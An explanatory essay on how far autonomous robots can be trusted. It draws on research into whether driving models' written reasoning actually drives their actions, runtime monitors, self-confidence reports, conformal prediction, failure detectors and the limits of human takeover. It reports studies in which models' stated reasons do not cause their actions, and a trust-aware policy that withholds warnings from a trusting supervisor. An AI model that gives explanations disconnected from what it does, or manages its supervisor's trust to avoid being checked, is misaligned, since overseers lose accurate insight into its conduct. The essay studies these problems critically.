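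Many newer robots have no separate decision layer to record. They use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they act. The text can read like a BDI agent's reasons, but the movement may not depend on it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. They compared this with how far it moved when they blanked the model's cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far as blanking the cameras did, on average, while changing the text's meaning moved it only about 3% as far. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, was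 more sensitive to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%.

They also compared each model's stated direction with the direction of its path. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, about what chance would give. The comparison uses only the side on which the path ends, so it may wrongly count a mismatch when a car nudges left in a lane that bends right. Relying on agreement alone is risky, because AutoVLA's words nearly always fitted its path, yet changing their meaning usually made little difference to the path.

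*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar disconnection. In the same scene, driving models planned almost identical paths whether they were given a rationale for braking hard, turning or accelerating, as long as they had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found the opposite in work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Written reasoning can therefore drive a decision, and engineers have to test each model to find out whether it does. But they also found that models performed better, in driving and in handling objects, when they decided first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after the decision cannot have produced it. If this finding holds up, designers may have to give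 up some performance to get reasons that an inspector can use. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model also differed in their training, which could explain some of the difference in performance.

Training can make a model's words and actions more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving model for keeping its observations, reasons and actions in line with one another. Another AI model judged 61.4% of its outputs on German roads to be consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded for the accuracy of its path. The model trained for consistency had a path error about 4% larger. The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and acted on it for that reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with about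 three (4.5%) for the other models. These counts are too small to establish an advantage, and all the rates are very low.

Foutter and colleagues also point out that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. A model can write a consistent account while computing its action in some other way. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking at run time whether a robot's actions fit its written plan. This check can catch a mismatch, but it has the same limit, because a match doesn't show that the plan caused the action.

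### When the belief is wrong

Critics of the inspectable design object that the difficult part of the judgement comes before the part that can be inspected. An experienced firefighter's skill lies largely in interpreting smoke, heat and the feel of the floorboards. If a neural network does that interpretation and outputs "the floor is safe", the model checker verifies only the easy step that follows.

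Bloomfield and Rushby accept that safety checks are no use if the robot's model of the world is wrong, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never determined where she was heading. A proof that the car would always brake for a pedestrian it had identified in its path would not have saved her.

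Defenders reply that engineers can check a proof's assumptions while the robot is working. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that detects when an assumption is violated and then switches control to a backup controller that engineers have verified by conventional means. The backup can be much less capable than the main controller because it only has to keep the system safe. For example, an ordinary navigation system can detect that a drone is leaving its permitted airspace and steer it back, regardless of the learned software's commands. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that is meant to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal.

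This works fairly well for the robot's own footing. If its beliefs include "this board will hold me" and the board sinks under a test press, a monitor can detect the conflict without interpreting an image, and the backup controller can stop the robot. The robot may still be in danger, because the fire could be weakening the boards under its other feet. A monitor also checks only the assumptions that someone wrote down, although detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to widen that coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby add that simple monitors tend to miss some hazards and respond abruptly to others. More perceptive monitors need learned perception themselves, which brings back the original problem.

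The stretcher party is harder to protect, because no backup controller can take over once people are on the boards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers sometimes change the task until a simple check is enough, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track. A fire service could similarly let the robot approve only floors that a crew had inspected from below. That rule would be easy to verify, but the robot could not then approve the living-room floor, because nobody can get into the burning basement beneath it.

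## The case for trusting a robot that recognises its limits

A robot restricted to floors that a crew has inspected from below couldn't reach the casualty across the living room. An alternative is to let it attempt harder floors and rely on it to recognise the ones it can't judge. No robot will be competent everywhere, so on this view we should trust the robot that can tell when its judgement is unreliable and then asks for help, slows down or stops.

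Suppose one robot judges 95 floors in 100 correctly but doesn't indicate which five it got wrong. A second robot would get only 85 right if it judged them all, but it refers 20 to a person, including 14 of the 15 it would get wrong, so it makes only one mistake on the 80 it judges alone. The second robot's answers are therefore safer to follow, provided that somebody can deal with the referrals. Its warnings would also improve what Lee and See call resolution, because they would give the rescuers a reason to trust it more on some floors than on others.

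People expect professionals to recognise their limits, as a junior doctor does when calling a consultant, although human confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. Engineers would also need evidence that a robot can recognise its limits. They would have to test it on as many floors as any other robot, counting only the floors it judges without help.

### Machine self-confidence

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use the term machine self-confidence for a robot's assessment of its own competence at a task. The robot calculates this assessment, and the term doesn't imply that the robot feels confident. They divide machine self-confidence into five factors.

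| Factor | What the robot would assess at the living-room door |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether "reach the casualty" also means keeping the floor fit for the stretcher party |
| Validity of its model and data | Whether boards behave as its model of the house predicts |
| Quality of its solver | Whether its planner has found a good enough route in the time available |
| Expected outcome | How likely the best available route is to end well |
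| Past experience | How it has done on similar floors |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations for only two of these, solver quality and expected outcome. For solver quality, the robot compares its planner's results with those it would expect from a slower, more trusted planner. For expected outcome, it simulates the task many times and compares the results with a minimum the user has set.

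Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used the second calculation for a simulated robot crossing a grid with hidden craters. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater and 1 for each move. Suppose it runs 100 simulations, reaching the goal in 90 and scoring 80 each time, and falling into a crater in 10 and scoring −110 each time. If the user's minimum score is zero, the gains total 7,200 and the losses 1,100, a ratio of about 6.5. The robot converts such a ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 and reports one of five levels, from "very bad" to "very good".

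The robot's confidence report can be no better than the simulation. If the simulated house has no fire in the basement, the robot will cross safely in all 100 runs and report very good confidence. A check on the validity of the model should catch this. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* offers ideas for such a check but no finished method. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that monitors the quality of its model during the task and reassesses its confidence when the quality drops. In simulated and live tests, the check detected unexpected disturbances to the robot. The check might respond to a board that sank further than the model predicted, but probably not to a joist that was burning through but hadn't yet moved.

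### Whether confidence reports help people

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to supervise the robot on the grid. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. They had significantly fewer failures with accurate reports of the robot's confidence than with no reports. They also abandoned more tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up. Giving up can be the right response when the robot reports that it is likely to fail, but in a rescue it could leave someone without help.

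The reports had less effect on people's stated trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly, whereas people rated a robot that drove well much higher than one that often moved at random. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise a similar result from 255 people who decided whether to dispatch a delivery truck. Confidence reports strongly improved their scores, but had a weaker effect on stated trust and barely changed how long they took to decide.

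This is a respectable result for the reports, because the rescuers' safety depends on what they do rather than on their questionnaire answers. An earlier survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), recommends that designers try to influence people's behaviour towards a machine directly, because the trust people report can differ from how they act.

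A smaller study, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), found a large effect on trust itself. People worked with two image classifiers, each of which was right 80% of the time. One measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen label. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round, eight people reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with the second network. They had a good basis for this, because after every image they saw the classifier's label and could judge whether it had been right to ask for help. The operator of a rescue robot will seldom get such prompt feedback.

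### Robots that ask for help

An operator who sees that a robot's confidence is "good" still doesn't know how often the robot is right when it reports that level. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a large language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, was designed for instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

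The language model proposes several next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so the engineers first collect calibration cases for which they know the right option. Each case's error score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.

With 400 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st smallest error score. To find this position, the engineers multiply 401 (the 400 old cases plus the new one) by 0.85, which gives 340.85, and round up. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the threshold is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%.

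If the 341st score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose it gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and a third option 0.15. It keeps both bowls and asks the person to choose between them. If the probabilities were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 instead, it would keep only the first option and go ahead without asking.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. They tuned this method to match KnowNo's planning accuracy in simulation. The results below are of historical interest because they come from PaLM 2, a language model that Google has long since replaced.

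| Experiment | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets and asked for help less often than the simpler method, although it still asked in most trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers its choice of action but not its ability to carry it out. The sorting task took several steps, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences and scored each sequence by the correct step the model had rated least likely.

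### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, that the language model has an accurate description of the scene, and that the person gives the right answer. The last assumption is reasonable for the bowls, because the person knows which one she meant. But the operator outside the burnt house doesn't know whether the floor will hold, so the robot can't find out by asking her. KnowNo therefore works well when instructions are ambiguous, but is much less useful when the evidence is.

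The 85% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With the 341st smallest score as the threshold, about one set in a hundred would leave the true rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, which meets the target rate for at least 99 sets in 100. For 400 cases and an 85% target, this is the 357th smallest score, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

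The stricter threshold still applies to an average over easy and hard cases. If 80 cases in 100 are easy and the method succeeds in 95% of those, it can fail in more than half of the 20 hard cases and still reach 85% overall. A fire-damaged floor is likely to be one of the hard cases.

The operator also wants to know how often the robot is right when it doesn't ask, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose it asks in 67% of cases and acts alone in the other 33%. The method may leave out the right option in 15% of all cases, and all of these could be cases in which the robot acts alone. It could then be wrong in 15 of every 33 such cases, or about 45%, without violating the guarantee. Engineers would have to measure that rate separately.

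The target is also a poor measure of the robot's own ability, because the 85% applies to the robot and a well-informed person working together. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo still met its planning target with GPT-3.5, a model whose answers were biased towards certain option letters, but it asked for help in 86% of kitchen cases.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot can't rely on its calibration cases when a new case is unlike them, so it also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a system that reads road signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the system's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The system may also have failed to learn a third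 sign that was in the data, because of how its engineers set up the training. A detector that compares new images with the training images has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it may miss the unlearned sign because that sign resembles images in the training data.

One common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements usually vary together. For example, let x be a floor's surface temperature and y the thickness of the smoke, both scaled so that the training data have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the squared distance of a new floor from the average is

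(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

A hot floor under thick smoke (x = 1.5, y = 1.5) scores about 2.4. A cool floor under thick smoke (x = −1.5, y = 1.5) scores 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The robot at the living-room door faces a similar conflict between a cool surface and smoke from the basement, and this sort of detector could prompt it to be careful.

However, the detector can only use what the sensors pick up. A tiled floor on engineered joists may look exactly like the tiled floors on solid timber in the training data. The input is then familiar, so the robot gets no warning that the floor may burn through sooner.

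### Detecting failures as they develop

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation and fail in a familiar one, so some researchers try to detect failure directly while the robot is working. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signals for vision-language-action models. One is the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from values inside the neural network instead of from sensor readings. The other is inconsistency between successive plans. These models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans keep differing where they overlap, the robot is probably in difficulty. The detector raises an alarm when either signal passes its threshold, and it needs no examples of failure, which can be expensive and dangerous to collect.

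Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on two models and six real-world tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. They measured its precision (the share of alarms that correspond to real failures) and its recall (the share of failures that set off an alarm). Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. They summarised performance at all thresholds as the area under a curve, which is 1 for a detector that can catch every failure without a false alarm. The area was 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for the other on a task with cups. These figures are useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use them to work out how many failures the detector would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise, at the threshold she uses.

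Other detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction. *SAFE* (2025) does this for a failure score meant to work on tasks new to the robot. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates its threshold on successful runs. If the engineers choose a 5% level, no more than about 5% of similar successful runs should set off a false alarm. The method does not limit missed failures, and its limit on false alarms holds only for runs like those in the calibration set. In *FailureSpot*, those runs come from tasks the detector has already seen. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether training and calibrating with deliberately altered examples makes a detector more robust when conditions change after deployment.

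Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, and the robot fails once in 100 runs. In 1,000 runs, the detector catches 9 of the 10 failures and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly 85% of its alarms are false. Rushby points out in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance. A rescue robot that stops for each one spends longer on a burning floor, and an operator who has seen dozens of them may dismiss the next real warning.

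### Deciding when to ask

A robot that doubts its own judgement shouldn't always ask for help, because the person may do no better. Let p be the chance that the robot is wrong if it decides alone, q the chance that the decision is wrong if a person helps, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of waiting for an answer. Asking is worthwhile when

(p − q)L > c.

Self-confidence methods estimate p. But if the operator sees only data from the robot's sensors, q may be almost as large as p, and the delay could bring no benefit.

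*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) considers another reason for a robot to ask for help, which is that a distrustful supervisor may interrupt it anyway. In the experiment, people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when its path was clear and 75% when there were obstacles. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, gained 1 if the robot asked for help, and got none if the supervisor interrupted.

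Mangalindan and colleagues estimated from the behaviour of 33 people that supervisors with high trust let the robot attempt an obstructed object 94% of the time, and those with low trust 43%. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points on average. The robot can therefore expect about 1.18 points (0.94 × 1.25) from an attempt with a high-trust supervisor and about 0.54 with a low-trust one, compared with 1 point for asking for help. Attempting and asking are equally good when the robot puts the probability of high trust at about 0.73, which is also the threshold in the researchers' computed policy. Below it, the robot asks for help with obstructed objects. It never asks for help with unobstructed ones.

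Another 18 people then worked with this policy and with one that never asked. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, and the average trust ratings were 50.7 and 44.9. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the experiment didn't include a robot that asked about every obstructed object, so the benefit may have come from asking rather than from keeping track of trust. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking can repair trust. They estimated that a request about an obstructed object turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error was 17 percentage points, too large to establish any effect.

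This robot did not recognise its limits case by case. It had a 25% chance of failing on every obstructed object, whether or not the supervisor trusted it, and it stopped asking once it estimated that she did. In the burnt house, a policy like this would give the fewest warnings to the operator most likely to follow the robot onto a bad floor.

In a follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave the supervisor a second task, tracking a target, and considered her engagement as well as her trust. The new policy outperformed a baseline for most participants.

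*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the inequality above. Software on a tunnel-exploring robot learns to predict how well the robot would progress alone and how much a person's help would improve that progress. It learned from 134 simulated missions, with a penalty for requests that led to help but no progress. In a study with a physical robot, the policy reduced operators' workload compared with a fixed rule, which raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10. Exploration suits this kind of learning because the robot can measure its progress within seconds, whereas it would have no such result to learn from after advising someone to stay off a floor.

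### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But it also confirmed that so many cars asked for help at about the same time that some waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

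Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests for help a minute, and the city's cars normally send five a minute in total. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks for help has 400 requests ahead of it and will wait 20 minutes. Staffing for an average day, or even a busy one, doesn't solve this, because a single event can make every car in the city need help at once.

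Waymo responded by updating its cars with more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This is sensible for dark traffic lights, but the cars now make more of the judgements they used to refer to a person. A fire service with one robot and one operator is less likely to face many requests at once, but if it sent ten robots into a burning block of flats, thick smoke could make all of them ask for help within the same minute.

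### When stopping is dangerous

At the living-room door, the robot can stop safely while it waits for an answer, although the casualty may not be able to wait. Halfway across the room, stopping may be dangerous for the robot as well. Rushby makes a similar point about aircraft. He objects that current automation hands control to the pilots without warning when flying gets difficult. Human pilots hand over control formally, saying "your airplane" and "my airplane", so that somebody is always flying. If automation has to do the same, it must keep flying until someone else has taken control, so it must be able to cope with conflicting information and situations that its designers did not foresee.

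Rushby's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. He argues that there was no truly safe way to fly the aircraft at that point, but that pilots are instructed to maintain pitch and thrust in this situation. Automation could have done that or something better.

Rushby acknowledges that this conflicts with the usual approach to certification, because the system would have to act when no available action meets the normal safety requirements. He warns that such a mode must not become a "getout", presumably one that lets designers treat any awkward situation as an exception. It also must not become a trap by switching on when nothing is wrong. Research continues on systems that have to manage without human help. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains*,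 for example, Ho (2026) aims to combine planning under uncertainty, recovery from failure and explanation.

Suppose a board sinks under the rescue robot in the middle of the living room. The robot may correctly recognise that it can no longer judge the floor. If it stands still, it keeps 50 kilograms on joists that may be burning, and if it turns back, it must cross boards that may have weakened since it tested them. A verified backup controller could make it stop, but stopping might be the wrong choice. The operator knows less about the boards than the robot does, so asking her would probably just take time. The robot has to choose its next step using the same judgement it has just found unreliable.

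## The case for keeping expert judgement with people

Some researchers would have the robot gather evidence and leave that judgement to a fire officer. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, is a prominent defender of this division of labour. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls flying F-18s when computers were new to the cockpit. About one person a month died during her three years on the aircraft, and she attributes all of those deaths to problems between people and machines.

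Cummings would automate a good deal, but she argues that machines become less dependable as a situation becomes less certain, because they work only with the possibilities that their designers or training data gave them. A person with the right experience can work out what is probably happening from a few odd details, including ones that nobody thought to give the machine.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

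In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) ranks tasks by the kind of thinking they need. She takes three levels from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, adds expertise as a fourth, and plots them against increasing uncertainty. The boundaries between levels are gradual.

| Level | What it takes | Example | What automation could do in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practised responses that correct errors as they appear | Holding an aircraft's heading, height and speed | Take over, if its sensors are reliable |
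| Rule | Recognising which procedure applies, then following it | Responding to an engine warning light | Possibly take over, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Making a plan from an understanding of how things work | Deciding to land an airliner on the Hudson River | Organise and filter information |
| Expertise | Quick judgement that comes from varied, uncertain cases | Flying by a pilot who has handled many system failures | Assist a person |

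In the burnt house, the robot uses skill to keep its balance and follows a rule when it lifts a foot that sinks more than 3 centimetres. It needs knowledge to conclude from a cool floor and a smoking basement window that the joists are probably burning. An expert would reach that conclusion quickly, even in a house unlike any she had been in.

The Hudson landing is the example at the knowledge level. In 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines, and the captain had to choose between ditching and trying to reach a nearby airport. He ran through the options in his head and chose the river. But Cummings also credits the Airbus's computers, which did much of the flying. When the engines fail, the computers trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal gliding speed and adjust the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand.

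Automation is strongest at the skill level because the machine can measure its error and correct it at once. People also tire of such work, and Cummings says they find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. At the rule level, software follows a procedure more consistently than a person, but it may select the wrong procedure, and it uses only the variables its designers expected to matter. For example, a route planner with no information about an accident will send a driver into the queue. At the knowledge level, there may be no agreed best answer to calculate. In 2014 Cummings also doubted that a computer could recognise a pattern it had never seen.

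She judges expertise by experience of failures, not by hours. She considers a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Repetition can make someone knowledgeable, but expertise comes from having to use that knowledge in very different conditions. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how such pilots perform. Still, her reasoning is plausible, since uneventful flights rarely give pilots the chance to discover mistakes in their understanding of the aircraft.

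### How driverless cars fail

In 2014 Cummings expected driverless cars to have extreme difficulty following a police officer's hand signals, because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Cummings has recently studied how the cars fail rather than their crash totals.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts California's driverless crashes in 2023 into four types, using companies' reports to federal regulators. In half of the crashes, the car was hit from behind, possibly after braking hard for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users. The car failed to detect something in 10%, and in 7% it sensed the scene correctly but chose a bad path. She says designers had anticipated only the last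 two types, and the others emerged when the cars went onto public roads.

The 50% figure is uncertain because crash reports can show that a car braked and another vehicle hit it from behind, but not always what the software detected. This is presumably why the category is called "possible" false detections. About 30% of human drivers' crashes are also of this kind. In an earlier paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings attributed only about 20% of crashes to false detections, twice the share she attributed to missed ones. The two figures would agree if the earlier one counted only the excess over the human 30%, but she doesn't say whether it did.

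Shares also don't show how often the cars crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. A fleet that had 40 crashes over the same distance, and was hit from behind in half of them, would have a higher share of that type but only 20 such crashes. The four types are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether the cars are safer than people.

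A 2023 crash in San Francisco clearly illustrates a failure at the knowledge level. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings points out that its camera had detected a pedestrian and its accelerometers had registered a collision. The car had no sensor that could see beneath it, so it would have had to infer where she was. Almost any human driver who had seen her disappear in front of the bonnet would have inferred that she was under the car.

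Cummings goes further and says that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because remote workers help every company's cars. She concludes that any claim that AI drives better than people is false. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a remote worker who responds to a request from a stationary car can help it out of a confusing junction but can't prevent a collision half a second away. The low rate of injury crashes must therefore be due in large part to the cars themselves, even if people still handle many of the ambiguous cases.

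### Weapons and the tests Cummings wants

Cummings's example of a decision that needs the highest level of judgement comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A factory in Iraq had a sign in English saying that it made baby milk. American forces bombed it and said that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Whoever chose the target had to consider, under time pressure, what the factory had made in the past, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. No drone could have weighed those questions. But the example is awkward for her case, because people made the decision and others still dispute whether it was right.

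In her 2025 paper, Cummings calls for a ban on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in the control of any weapon. The ban would last until engineers can predict when such systems will hallucinate (produce false output) and developers have access to realistic test sites. She would also keep generative AI out of other safety-critical systems, and in her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she says it should "never" be used in them. Some of her evidence is dated, such as a finding that GPT-4 produced successful plans in only about 12% of attempts. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and much more capable models have replaced it. But her demand for a way to predict errors doesn't depend on that figure, because a more capable system can still make errors nobody can foresee.

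Cummings considers a ban on all AI in weapons impractical because smart-home devices and airliner route planners use the same methods. She also thinks weapons move too fast for anyone to supervise them usefully, so people would have to exercise their judgement beforehand, by certifying the system. She wants certification to use physical test ranges and standard test protocols, which countries could develop together. She thinks simulation isn't enough because it would not have exposed the false detections that caused the largest group of crashes. She also wants companies to share what they learn from accidents, as airlines did in the 1990s.

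Cummings has run physical tests of this kind. Her team drove cars in automatic mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour a couple of hundred times, and she told Physics Today that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. So for machines that act too fast for a person to step in, she asks for much the same evidence as people who trust a measured record.

### Surgery since 2014

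In 2014 even the most advanced surgical robots were teleoperated, with a surgeon guiding the instruments. Cummings explained that their sensors were not reliable enough for a machine to correct its own movements. Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, meaning no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review of the field. Research robots, however, have moved well beyond teleoperation.

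In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University, led by Axel Krieger, reported that a robot called SRT-H had carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself. Science Friday discussed the work with him in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The robot clipped and cut the artery and the bile duct, which is roughly a third of the operation. One neural network chose the next step and put it into words, and a second turned those words into movements. The team tested the robot on eight sets of pig gallbladders and livers, which they had removed from the animals, according to GDN Online.

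According to ZME Science, SRT-H completed all 17 steps in each of the eight trials and corrected itself about six times per procedure, so it made mistakes regularly but recovered from them. Danford (2025) reports in *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback* that the robot was slower than a surgeon, although the university described the results as comparable to an expert's. Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, using the same 95% interval as for the grasping robots.

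These organs were also much easier to operate on than a patient, because they had no blood pressure, did not move with breathing, and no mistake could kill anyone. Changing the tissue alone can make a large difference. In *SurgVIL* (2026), one policy succeeded at a needle task in 17 of 20 attempts on a practice pad but in only 1 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. After its original training data was doubled, it failed all 20 attempts on the pig tissue. Adding the same amount of data from a second source raised its successes there to 10 of 20.

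Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix, or rehearsing its removal, in four live rabbits. They then tried the robot on four more. In three, it gripped the appendix, lifted it and made the cut with an electrically heated instrument in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the controls of the arms. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the learned policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

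The robot's movements depended on which of four phases the operation had reached. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random choice would have, so the surgeon still had to press a key to tell the robot when each phase began. In earlier simulations, Yee and colleagues had found that the robot got as far as closing its instrument on the tissue without a safety violation in 81% of runs when it was given the correct phase, compared with 25% when it used the software's estimate.

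In a more modest form of autonomy, the surgeon operates throughout. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera view during complete soft-tissue operations on live subjects. The system provided a better view than a human assistant did and was associated with a lower workload. Cummings recommended a similar arrangement for the upper levels, with automation helping a person who still makes the decisions.

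### The limits of human takeover

Keeping a person in charge is a weak safeguard if she can't do the job when she has to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this case about chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She therefore gets the hardest interventions, while the machine does the routine work that would have kept her in practice.

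A skilled operator who stops controlling a plant by hand loses her timing, so she may make the process less stable when she takes over. She also finds it harder to recall how the plant behaves. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire the same skill. If a fire crew meets 40 doubtful floors a year and a robot judges all but the four hardest, the officer no longer gets the ordinary cases from which she learned what a sound floor feels like.

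An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The robot's operator has no such time if a board sinks when the robot is halfway across the room. Some floors in the furnace tests collapsed in less than 15 minutes.

Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. More recently, Cummings's team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. She told Physics Today that it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even when they were doing the driving. Lower brain activity is a bad sign for a system that relies on someone to intervene within seconds, though it isn't a direct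 measure of reaction time.

Remote supervisors also face delay. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. Cummings uses the loss of the drone to show that it could not cope with a situation it had no rules for. But the drone had human supervisors, who could not step in because of the time delay. She also warns that supervisors who receive too much false information under time pressure may start following the machine without question. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that this tendency, together with political pressure and opaque systems, has made human checks on AI targeting largely nominal.

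Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if engineers installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the human supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. Because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, she would teach operators general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice at work.

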